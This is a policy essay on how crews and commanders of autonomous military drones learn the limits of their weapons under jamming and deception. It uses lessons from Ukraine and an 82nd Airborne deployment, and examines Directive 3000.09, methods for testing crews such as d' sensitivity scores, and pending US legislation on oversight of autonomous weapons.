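The link between drone and operator is a critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, according to CSIS. If jamming, distance or a hill cuts the link, most drones crash or drift off course. Both sides in Ukraine have therefore looked for ways to finish an attack without it. Some drones navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images, and others can keep following a target the pilot has chosen. Software that recognises targets and helps with navigation is already routine there.

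Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS paper, estimated in an earlier report, from March 2025, that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An increase that large would be hard to achieve with training alone. But her figures do not come from a controlled trial, and units that receive the new drones may also have better pilots and easier targets.

Each remedy replaces one limit with another, and users have to learn the new one. Fibre-optic drones, which both sides adopted widely from 2024, are the simplest example. They trail a thin cable that carries the picture and the commands, so radio jamming can't cut the link, but a tree or a passing vehicle can break the cable.

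| Remedy | What the operator has to learn | What the commander has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | Which routes will snag or break it | The length of cable limits the range, so the crew may have to move closer to the enemy |
| Navigation by images of the ground | Fog, snow or heavy shelling can make the ground look different from the stored image | A route that worked last month may need new images |
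| Following a chosen target after the link fails | The drone may lose the target behind smoke and pick up something near it | Nobody may be able to call off the attack in its last seconds |
| Software that recognises targets | A decoy may get a high score | The software may recognise a type of tank without knowing which side is using it |

Telling friendly vehicles from enemy ones is a serious problem in Ukraine because both armies use Soviet-designed models. A commander who knows that friendly tanks have entered an area should not send a drone to attack tanks there autonomously, however accurately it recognises tanks.

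It is less clear whether anyone has removed the operator altogether. CSIS wrote in July 2026 that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that takes a goal, plans its route, navigates without satellites, finds the target and decides how to strike it. Yet in the same paper, CSIS wrote that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine, and named the Russian V2U drone as the closest anyone has come. Ukraine's military intelligence said in June 2025 that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself.

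The two statements are compatible only if "fully autonomous" means less than "end-to-end". If the Ukrainian description is right, the V2U meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system, but end-to-end autonomy is a higher bar. The CSIS claim therefore did not mean that autonomous weapons were absent from the battlefield, and it does not prove that they are absent in December 2026. Investigators can learn from wreckage what hardware and software a drone carried, but not how often such drones chose the right target. Even the Russian crews may not know, because a drone that has lost its link cannot send back a picture of what it hit.

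### How Ukrainian crews learn

A Ukrainian strike with a single small drone usually takes three to six people, according to CSIS. A pilot flies the drone, another person watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to attack. This helps against interference because someone other than the pilot is looking for it. A pilot struggling with a bad video picture may blame the battery, while a colleague at the feeds can see that a jammer has just come on. The commander is also close enough to hear the pilot's doubts before deciding.

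Much of the teaching developed outside the established military schools. Combat brigades and volunteer organisations started their own drone courses, including the 3rd Assault Brigade's Killhouse academy and the volunteer project Victory Drones. Instructors with recent combat experience can describe the jamming they faced and ask their old units whether it has changed since. The quality of teaching is uneven, however, because a pilot who has survived a year at the front may be a poor teacher or may know only one sector.

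Public accounts describe pilots' courses in more detail than any training for the officers above them. A battalion commander with 20 crews has to decide which areas to avoid and which weapons have stopped working, and probably learns to do this mostly on the job. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, helps by combining reports from drones, satellites, electronic-warfare sensors and civilians on one map. Volunteers began it in 2016 and added functions as front-line units asked for them. It could carry one crew's warning to other units within minutes, far sooner than any course could, but it would spread a convincing false report just as fast.

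Patt told Congress that a new weapon typically performs at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. That is a rough generalisation, and some weapons keep working much longer, but Excalibur lost nearly all its accuracy in six weeks. Training can take longer than that to adapt. Suppose front-line crews take a week to understand a new kind of jamming, the school takes two weeks to change its lesson, the course lasts four, and the graduate needs one more to reach a unit. Even a pilot who heard the lesson on the first day of the course would not use it until eight weeks after the jamming appeared.

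A jammer's location may change overnight and a safe radio setting within weeks, but the habit of comparing the camera picture with the map should remain useful for years. A school can sensibly concentrate on lasting skills like this and leave the fast-changing details to the unit, provided the unit does teach them. New pilots who arrive during heavy fighting may miss this training.

Ukraine also shares its lessons with other countries. NATO and Ukraine opened a joint centre for analysis, training and education in Bydgoszcz, Poland, in February 2025. In March 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said Ukrainian officials were helping five countries in the Middle East and Gulf region against Iranian drones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army will shut down a unit in Europe focused on learning drone warfare* (2026). The drones are similar enough for this help to be useful, but Ukrainian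 advisers would have to find out which parts of their advice depend on Russian jammers, Ukrainian terrain or a cold winter.

### The 82nd Airborne in the Middle East

The United States got its own wartime experience in 2026, when Iranian Shahed drones killed American troops and brought down an Army helicopter. The Pentagon sent large numbers of new weapons to the region. In November the trade site Soldier Systems Daily (2026) carried an official announcement that more than 25,000 autonomous and counter-drone systems had gone to Central Command during the year. That figure does not show how well users understood the systems.

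The most detailed account from a unit comes from Lucas Ziller, a battalion operations officer in the 1st Brigade Combat Team of the 82nd Airborne Division when it deployed to the region. In *Building the Army's Human Advantage* (2026), an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that the Army is now shorter on people who can use autonomous systems than on the systems themselves.

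He describes a launch site where one computer could take in up to 20 sensor feeds at once. A brigade could have hundreds of feeds and even more machine-generated detections. The software sorts the detections first, and soldiers then check the important ones, look for false alarms and decide what to do when reports conflict. This work is harder than flying the drone. Soldiers move from operating to supervising, as John Hawley described in Patriot crews 20 years earlier, with the same risk that they will lose the skill they need to catch the software's mistakes.

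Ziller also expects more of commanders, who should know when to trust, question or override a machine's recommendation. He wants military education at every level to teach this. Interference makes this judgement harder. Ziller lists electronic attack, poor connections and "degraded algorithm performance" among the conditions crews must cope with, and a commander at headquarters may see only a detection with a label on it.

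The essay is an informed opinion. It reports no particular case of jamming or spoofing and does not measure whether better-trained soldiers made fewer mistakes. *The Last Mile of Pentagon Reform Runs Through the Brigade*, a first-hand account in War on the Rocks by a soldier from the same brigade, gives more practical detail, but it adds little independent support because it describes the same deployment.

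In the brigade's older method, junior paratroopers watched drone video, copied target positions into notebooks and passed them on by voice through several command posts. These soldiers had limited training and less than a year's experience of this work. The brigade spent about 3,500 hours of soldiers' time trying to connect its systems and ended up with a partly digital process. Operators still had to check and correct data that one system had translated badly for another, and send targets to the firing systems by hand.

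This slow process helped guard against deception because a wrong position passed through several people, any of whom might have noticed it, though each could also have copied it down wrongly. A faster connection removes the copying errors, but it also removes those chances to catch a false target. The effect of the faulty translations is harder to judge. Soldiers who correct bad data every day may become good at spotting a position that makes no sense, or they may come to treat every odd position as another software fault and miss one the enemy has falsified.

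In War on the Rocks, a soldier reports that minor changes to the way data moved between systems took a brigade weeks of coordination. If Patt's estimate of two weeks is roughly right, an enemy could change its methods before a brigade had permission to respond. The soldier wants commanders closer to the fighting to have more authority over such changes, but accepts that the approvals protect networks and reduce the risk of targeting errors. The soldier also warns that one brigade's experience doesn't show that every unit has the same problems.

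### Keeping the people who have learned

The Army has started to treat this work as a profession. *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* (Nieberg, 2026) reported in August that soldiers were training in Arizona for a new specialty, 15X, in small unmanned aircraft. In October the Army announced another job, the robotics technician. These technicians will advise commanders on how best to use autonomous systems, according to *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (Fletcher, 2026). A brigade commander rarely has time to learn the faults of every drone, so the technicians could fill a gap if they know about interference and the commander listens to them.

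The Modern War Institute's *Want to Maximize Drone Integration in Close Combat* argues that the infantry should have a further specialty, because soldiers given drones as an extra duty become worse at both flying and infantry work. This is plausible, since a soldier who flies one afternoon a month will struggle to keep up with an enemy who changes methods every few weeks.

At the same time, the Army is breaking up a unit that existed to learn these lessons. In November 2025, 600 soldiers of the 173rd Airborne Brigade in Europe formed an experimental drone battalion that built drones, tried designs that resist jamming and studied Ukraine's methods. In August 2026, officials said General Christopher LaNeve, the acting Army chief of staff, had ordered the battalion to become ordinary infantry again, the Los Angeles Times reported. The Army said the unit would first finish two exercises in Germany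 and hand over its findings.

An experiment has to end at some point, and if the findings are good, the whole Army can use them. Leaders of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment said in October that every soldier should learn drone skills, which a single specialist battalion could not have achieved. But a written report records what a battalion concluded in September 2026, and the soldiers who could have recognised that a conclusion had gone out of date are returning to other work. The 82nd's people will at least keep learning for longer, because the Army extended the division's deployment to a full year (Slayton, 2026, *Army extends 82nd Airborne Division’s Middle East deployment to a full year*).

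### Faster than doctrine, or always out of date?

Many who study the war conclude that skilled crews adapt faster than anyone can write doctrine. Their best recent example is the Ukrainian drone units that beat an American brigade at Combined Resolve in spring 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?* attributes the win to four and a half years of tacit knowledge, learned on the job and hard to write down. It says training in the United States cannot reproduce this knowledge. On this view, an army should keep experienced crews together, let them change their methods and worry less about the manual.

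The same events may also suggest that no trained understanding stays reliable for long. An artillery officer who believed that Excalibur hit 70% of the time was right at first and badly wrong six weeks later, without having forgotten anything. The enemy is only one source of change. Ziller points out that updates and new recognition models may alter a system during a single campaign, and he thinks soldiers at the front will need to make some of these changes themselves. Two neighbouring companies could then have identical-looking drones that make different mistakes, and a soldier who moved between them would expect the wrong ones. If a weapon changes faster than its users can learn its limits, an army would do better to simplify the weapon or restrict its use than to lengthen the training.

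The record of the war can't show which habits help crews survive, partly because it comes mostly from people who did. Suppose 100 crews each have an even chance of lasting six months, whatever they do. About 50 will survive, and most of those will be able to name a habit they believe saved them. Crews who had the same habit and died can't correct them. Both governments also keep their worst failures secret and publicise their successes.

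Differences in equipment further complicate the comparison. Ukraine gives units points for confirmed strikes, which they can exchange for more drones and other equipment. A well-trained unit may therefore earn better equipment and then perform better because of it. Analysts can separate the effects of training and equipment only if otherwise similar units happen to have had the same drones but different training.

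The case for adaptable crews is stronger for operators who see the result of every flight. A pilot whose drones start to drift at the same crossroads learns within a day that something has changed. The argument from constant change applies more to commanders, who may approve an attack based on last month's hit rate. They often hear about successes before failures, and may hear nothing if the drone has lost its link. If every such figure came with a date and a note of the jamming at the time, commanders would at least know how old their information is.

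## How training is measured and reviewed

In the American armed forces, the service that trained a crew or commander has the first responsibility for noticing when their knowledge of a weapon has gone out of date. For some weapons, three senior Pentagon officials share that responsibility. Directive 3000.09 requires both the service and the officials to make sure that people understand the weapon, but it provides no way to measure that understanding.

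### Three checks on training

The first check is certification. The Department of Defense requires the services to certify that operators have been trained in a weapon's capabilities, doctrine, and tactics, techniques and procedures, so that they can use it with appropriate judgement and care. A service could meet this requirement by recording that a soldier finished the course. Commanders need no certificate, so a battalion commander may decide where a drone searches, and what it does if it loses its link, without having shown that they know how it behaves.

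Commanders can have many types of weapon under them and change jobs often, so a full certificate for each weapon would take a lot of their time. This may be why they are left out. But a shorter certificate could cover only the decisions they make themselves, such as setting the search area and choosing the fallback.

The second check is the services' periodic review of training, doctrine, and tactics, techniques and procedures. The directive sets no interval for these reviews, so a service that reviewed a course in 2023 and plans its next review for 2033 could claim to comply. The directive also does not require a reviewer from outside the service or a published result.

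The third check is stricter and takes place before a new autonomous weapon enters service. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify, among other things, that the training, together with the weapon's controls and doctrine, has been "demonstrated" to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement. They must also verify that adequate training is available, in use and periodically reviewed, so that both groups understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions.

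"Demonstrated" is the most useful word in the directive's passages on training, because it means somebody has to watch trained people use the weapon, not just read a course outline. But officials make this check before the weapon enters service, when few people have taken the course and nobody has tested the training against a real enemy. Tests and exercises can provide some evidence by then, since the Department does not count them as fielding. After that, officials need not review the training again unless the weapon changes.

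### Weapons that skip the senior review

The directive exempts many weapons from review by the three officials. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed unmanned vehicles are also exempt if they are meant to attack equipment rather than people. For bases and crewed ships and vehicles, this exemption covers only defense against sudden or massed attacks.

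| Weapon and use | Service certifies operators | Service reviews training periodically | Senior officials check training before fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| New autonomous drone that searches for launchers | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver |
| Operator-supervised gun that defends a crewed ship from missiles | Yes | Yes | No |
| Semi-autonomous homing missile | Yes | Yes | No |
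| Unarmed drone that finds targets for another weapon | Not under this directive | Not under this directive | No |

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is odd because some homing missiles qualify for it only with good training, yet no senior official has to check that training.

The Department presumably exempted defensive weapons because the services have used them for decades and they must fire within seconds. Those are fair reasons not to treat a ship's gun as new technology, but Patriot and Aegis are also defensive weapons, and both have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft. The exemption depends on what a weapon is meant to attack. Missiles are equipment, but in 2003 Patriot mistook piloted fighters for missiles, and a rule based on the intended target doesn't protect against that error.

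If a combatant commander wants to use an exempt weapon in a way the exemptions don't cover, such as sending a defensive system to hunt for targets, the senior officials must first approve the weapon. This is sensible, because a crew trained to defend a base may know little about how the same software behaves over a town.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not remove the service's own duties, so the crew should still get a course and a certificate, but nobody outside the service has to confirm that the course works. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason for it, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The notice does not have to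 describe the crew's training, and it may arrive after the weapon has been in use for a month.

### When the weapon or the enemy changes

A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if it differs substantially enough to fall outside the original approval, whether in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the countermeasures the Department expects an enemy to use. The officials would then review training again.

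The rule refers to modified versions and variants of a weapon, so it covers a new classifier better than a new enemy decoy. If the enemy changes its decoys and the weapon stays the same, it is unclear whether anyone has to repeat the review. The services must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings and should notice a new decoy that way, but this leads only to more tests of the weapon.

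Software can also change in steps too small to trigger a review. If a classifier gets ten updates in a year and each changes its answer for 2% of objects, no single update looks substantial, but by the end of the year the classifier may give a different answer for almost a fifth of objects. Testers must check after each change that critical safety features still work, and must test any new operating state, such as a new way of searching. But a retrained classifier can make new mistakes without having a new operating state, so it may pass those tests while its crews keep watching for the old mistakes.

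A short note with each update could list the mistakes that have changed, and the unit could retest a few crews. The directive requires neither, but these steps would take little work compared with a senior review and would reach people who use the weapon.

### Asking people what they know

A written test is the easiest way to check understanding. It can show whether an operator knows what the drone does after it loses its link, which every operator should know. Definition questions work less well, because someone can define spoofing and still not suspect it when it happens. A better question presents a map that shows the drone inside its search box and a camera picture that shows a river, which the map places 400 metres outside the box. The operator then has to say where the drone is and what it will do next.

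An overall pass mark can hide a poor understanding of enemy interference. If four of 20 questions concern interference and the pass mark is 80%, an operator can get all four wrong and still pass. A service that wants to test this understanding needs to mark those questions separately. It could also ask trainees how sure they are of each answer, because an operator who says they are 90% sure of ten answers but gets only six right is more dangerous than one who gets six right and knows they are guessing.

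Trust questionnaires measure users' own views of a system. The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which Heather Wojton and colleagues published in 2020, comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. Users rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Four statements are about whether users think they understand the system, including its limitations, and five are about whether they think it performs well and feel comfortable relying on it.

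A tester can hand out nine statements in a few minutes at the end of a trial, which helps when the crew is tired and range time is short. The answers can also reveal problems that scores don't show. A crew that performs well but reports that it doesn't understand the weapon may have been lucky, or may be following a drill that will stop working when conditions change.

But an operator who claims to understand a weapon's limits may be wrong. One of the nine statements is about rarely being surprised by the system, and a crew that never notices a false position will not be surprised by it. For the statements about performance, nobody can tell whether a higher score is better without knowing how well the weapon works. If jamming ruins the weapon's accuracy, a good course should lower its users' trust. A service that treated rising trust as proof of successful training would reward instructors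 for teaching overconfidence.

The two parts of the scale are most useful alongside other results. Testers could compare people's self-reported understanding with their scores on a knowledge test, and their trust with the weapon's actual accuracy, with and without interference.

### Watching what they decide

To find out what an operator does when a plausible target appears on the screen, testers have to show a crew a mix of outputs that the testers know are right or wrong, and record which ones the crew accepts. Test papers and questionnaires don't show this. Here is an invented result for a crew that sees 20 right and 20 wrong outputs before training, and 20 of each afterwards.

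| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct decisions in total | 27 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
| Sensitivity (d') | About 1.4 | About 1.9 |

The total is the number of correct outputs the crew accepted plus the number of wrong ones it rejected. It rose from 27 (19 + 8) before training to 33 (17 + 16) afterwards, so the crew improved overall. But the crew also rejected three correct outputs instead of one, which in battle might mean two more launchers left able to fire.

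A crew's total score can rise because the crew has learned to tell right outputs from wrong ones, or because it has become more suspicious of everything. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called sensitivity, or d' ("d-prime"), which comes from the mathematics of detecting signals in noise.

The idea is that each output looks more or less believable to the crew. Correct outputs look more believable on average, but the two groups overlap, and the crew accepts everything above some cut-off. A more suspicious crew raises its cut-off. A crew that has learned which signs to look for sees the two groups further apart, and d' is the distance between their averages, in standard deviations. It assumes that both groups follow a bell curve of the same width. The formula is:

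d' = z(share of correct outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Before training, the shares of correct and wrong outputs accepted are 95% and 60%, which gives 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39. After training, they are 85% and 20%, which gives 1.04 − (−0.84) = 1.88. A crew that accepted wrong outputs as often as correct ones would score zero, however cautious it was.

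Greater suspicion alone could have produced about half of the improvement in the total. If the crew had become no better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, with its sensitivity still at 1.39, and had only moved its cut-off to the midpoint between the two groups, it would have accepted about 15 correct outputs and five wrong ones. Its correct decisions would then have risen from 27 to 30.

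With so few trials, the rise in d' of about 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.7, so it could easily be chance. The fall in wrong acceptances from 12 to 4 is stronger evidence. If training had made no difference and each decision were independent, a gap that large would occur only about 2% of the time. The testers could reasonably tell the unit that its crew now follows bad advice less often, but not that the crew has become better at telling good advice from bad.

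The share of wrong outputs in the test also affects whether training appears to help, as in the earlier example of the 100 radar contacts. After training, this crew rejects an extra 10% of correct outputs and catches an extra 40% of wrong ones, so it makes fewer errors overall only if more than one in five outputs is wrong. In the test, half were wrong, far more than the crew would see in a quiet month.

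These figures count all errors equally, but missing a launcher and hitting a village with a missile have different consequences, and the commander has to decide how to weigh them. Testers should therefore report both error rates and the test conditions rather than a single score.

### How many clean trials are enough

Even a crew with a perfect score, rejecting 20 wrong outputs out of 20, could still have a true error rate as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. A crew that accepts 14% of wrong outputs has about a 5% chance (0.86²⁰) of rejecting all 20.

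| Wrong outputs shown, all rejected | Highest true error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 14% |
| 59 | About 5% |
| 299 | About 1% |

At two minutes each, 59 trials take about two hours. This is quite feasible in a simulator, although the crew also needs to see plenty of correct outputs, or it will learn to reject everything. That many trials are not feasible in a field exercise, where one deception may take half a day to arrange.

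Testers can get more trials by pooling crews. Thirty crews with 20 trials each produce 600, enough to judge the average effect of a course fairly well. But a commander can't identify dangerous crews from an average, so a service may also need longer individual tests to certify people.

None of these limits applies to a deception that the test did not include, so the test needs new material whenever the enemy changes its methods. It also needs new material because crews will tell one another about the old.

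Commanders are harder to test this way because they make fewer decisions, and each one takes longer. Testers could show a commander 20 short attack plans, half of them flawed. For example, a plan might set the search box too close to a village for a drone without backup navigation. The commander would approve, change or reject each plan. This measures the judgement that Directive 3000.09 expects of commanders, and it requires only paper and someone who knows the weapon well enough to write the plans.

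### The test office

The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is best placed to run or oversee such tests. It is independent of the people who buy weapons and reports to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense. Under the directive, it judges whether the weapons it oversees have been rigorously tested in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. It approves test plans for major programmes and others it designates, so it may never review a cheap drone bought quickly.

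The office has sometimes judged training too. In the early 2010s, about a decade after the shootdowns of 2003, it reported that Patriot training did not prepare operators for complex engagements, and that it had seen the same problem in earlier trials. The finding shows that an outside tester can identify a weakness in training and report it publicly, but that reporting it doesn't fix it.

Public reports seldom give much more detail. Part of the office's work is classified or restricted, partly for the good reason that a list of what crews fail to notice would help an enemy. But a service could publish how many crews it tested, how many trials each had and whether an outsider chose the deceptions, without revealing the deceptions themselves. No audit of that kind appears to have been published for an autonomous weapon, so outsiders can't tell whether the periodic reviews are thorough or perfunctory,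 or whether they happen at all.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 46, about half its previous number. The Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. In early December 2026 Congress had not passed a full-year defence budget, so the funding cut was still a proposal.

Cutting the office's tests of autonomous weapons is a poor way to save money, because a service has reason to be lenient when it tests a weapon it chose to buy, and further reason when it also decides how the enemy will behave in the test. Supporters of the cuts say that the office duplicates the services' own tests and slows down programmes, which may be partly true for a conventional lorry or radio.

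### The Senate's defence bill

Congress has been considering larger changes. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the U.S. Senate's annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, has one section on policy for autonomous weapons and another on how AI affects soldiers' skills. According to a summary by the Senate Armed Services Committee, the bill would put the Pentagon's review process into law, with standards for human judgement and testing, and create a central repository for incident reports.

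Much of the text on autonomous weapons follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a separate bill that the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June. The two bills are not identical. The Coons–Reed bill uses the directive's wording, that training be adequate, periodically reviewed and in use, and would make the director of the test office responsible for ensuring this. An official outside the service would have a continuing duty to review training, however the service had bought the weapon.

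The Coons–Reed bill would also make each approval valid for three years. After that, officials would have to verify again that the training lets commanders and operators use proper judgement. This would be the first fixed limit on how old such a check can be. Three years is still a long time when an enemy can change its methods within weeks. A "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon would also share its approval, so small software changes could again avoid a new check.

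The bill's exemptions are more worrying. Its policy would not cover operator-supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks, so the bill would not require the test office to check their crews' training. That could leave out Patriot crews, whose training the office has criticised before. The services would still have their duties under the directive, as long as the rewritten version keeps them.

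The bill would give the test office much more work while the Pentagon wants to cut the office's budget. If Congress imposed the duty and accepted the cut, the office might have to certify training based on documents the services send it. Senators will need to fund the duty for it to be effective.

The incident repository could be the most useful part of the Senate's plan. According to the Arms Control Association, it would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter because shootdowns are rare. If ten crews report that a weapon briefly labelled a friendly helicopter as hostile, instructors can teach other crews about the problem before anyone is killed.

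A repository will not contain failures that nobody noticed, and its numbers are easy to misread. A unit with 12 reports from 1,000 flights has a lower reported rate than one with three from 100, but it will look worse on a list that leaves out the number of flights, so reviewers need to know how often each unit used the weapon. A unit may also have more reports because its crews are more honest about failures. Crews will report more if a report can't end their careers.

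The House bill would set up a similar programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. That makes some form of incident reporting more likely to survive the negotiations.

For the skills assessment, the Pentagon would have to find out how using AI affects soldiers' ability to keep essential skills, and name a senior official to oversee the work. The concern is the one John Hawley raised about Patriot, that operators who supervise a machine gradually lose the knowledge they need to correct it. A good assessment would test people without the AI before they start using it and again a year later. If testing begins only after units have adopted the software, nobody will know what their soldiers could do before.

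The bill is unlikely to pass this year. According to *Defense Readout* (2026), a 17 November briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the committee approved the Senate bill in June by 18 votes to 9, but a vote to open debate failed on 14 July and the Senate has not returned to it. The House narrowly passed its own version on 22 July. Staff from the two armed services committees have been negotiating a compromise, and both bills expire if Congress does not enact one before 3 January 2027.

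Even then, the ideas may come back. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the committee that writes the Senate's version. A bill written next year might be closer to what he and Coons first proposed, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

### Who would own training

Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command could move responsibility for training before Congress decides how to check that training. The Senate bill would authorise a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. The Arms Control Association lists joint training and doctrine development among that command's responsibilities.

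The Senate's proposed command would also test weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) describes "special test and evaluation authorities", and the National Law Review says these would include authority over operational tests. The same article names a Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment under the Pentagon's own plan.

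One headquarters with all three jobs could learn quickly. If its testers found that a new jammer fooled crews, they could have the course changed the same week, whereas today they might have to persuade another organisation. The headquarters could also teach soldiers from different services the same response to the same failure. But it would be judging its own course for weapons it wanted to deploy, and a bad result would delay its plans. The services already run their own operational tests, so this conflict of interest is not new, but it becomes more serious if the independent office above them has too few people to check the results.

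The plan's legal basis is also unsettled. The president can create a combatant command without a new law, the National Law Review explains, but its four-star commander would need the Senate's approval, and the budget and acquisition powers that Hegseth wants may require legislation. By early December, support for the command in the defence bill looked "tenuous", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Vincent reports that, under the memo of 30 November, the Secretary of Defense can delegate whatever powers he already has if Congress does not act.

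Delegation could split responsibility for training between the services and the new command. The services would still have to certify operators and review courses under Directive 3000.09, while the command might write the joint course and decide what the weapons are for. The command's approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build and sustain unmanned weapons quickly and cheaply, and does not mention training. If a crew misunderstood a drone, the services and the command could each plausibly blame the other. The simplest fix would be for the rewritten directive to name who is responsible for each weapon's training and to name an outside reviewer.

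### Faster fielding or stricter review

Owen West and Max Strasiser run Project Agincourt, the team that is setting up the command. In a letter of 19 October, reported by MeriTalk, they wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. They also promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", because commanders have to be able to use them in combat.

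There is a good case for fielding weapons quickly. A review that takes a year may approve a weapon, and a course, for use against an enemy whose methods have since changed. Crews learn a weapon's faults by using it, so getting it earlier gives them more time to learn. Delay also causes casualties when soldiers face drones without a defence against them. It is healthy to distrust paperwork too, since a certificate of attendance at a course proves little.

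However, combat performance is a poor measure of understanding. A weapon's hit rate depends on the weapon, the crew and the enemy, and it leaves out mistakes that nobody saw. If money depends on combat results, units and manufacturers also have less reason to report near misses. Some lessons from combat are learned only after people have died, as the two airmen in the Tornado did.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes slow procurement and the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" in American training and doctrine. Faster procurement makes the training problem worse unless training speeds up too, because operators must learn the faults of each new weapon. According to the National Law Review, the Army plans to field autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance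 systems by fiscal 2028. That leaves little time to write the courses and even less to find out whether they work.

Stricter review has drawbacks too. If each software update needed three senior officials' signatures, units would put off useful updates, including those that fix dangerous errors. Reviewers can also demand more documents without learning anything about the crews. This could happen under the Coons–Reed bill's three-year approvals if each renewal only repeated the last one.

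Fast fielding conflicts less with testing crews than with testing the weapon itself. Testing new software for every fault may take months, but a few hours in a simulator can show whether a crew follows false targets. The Pentagon could allow fast fielding on condition that an outsider tests each crew this way before it deploys and again after any major update or new enemy countermeasure. Until they passed, crews that failed could keep the weapon in a mode that needs their approval for each attack, if it has such a mode and they can still check its targets.

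This would not work for every weapon. Someone has to build the simulator and find out what the enemy is doing, and a missile-defence crew can't approve each shot when missiles are seconds away. Those weapons have to be tested before deployment, and a commander should know the result and the number of trials before deciding how much to leave to the automatic mode.
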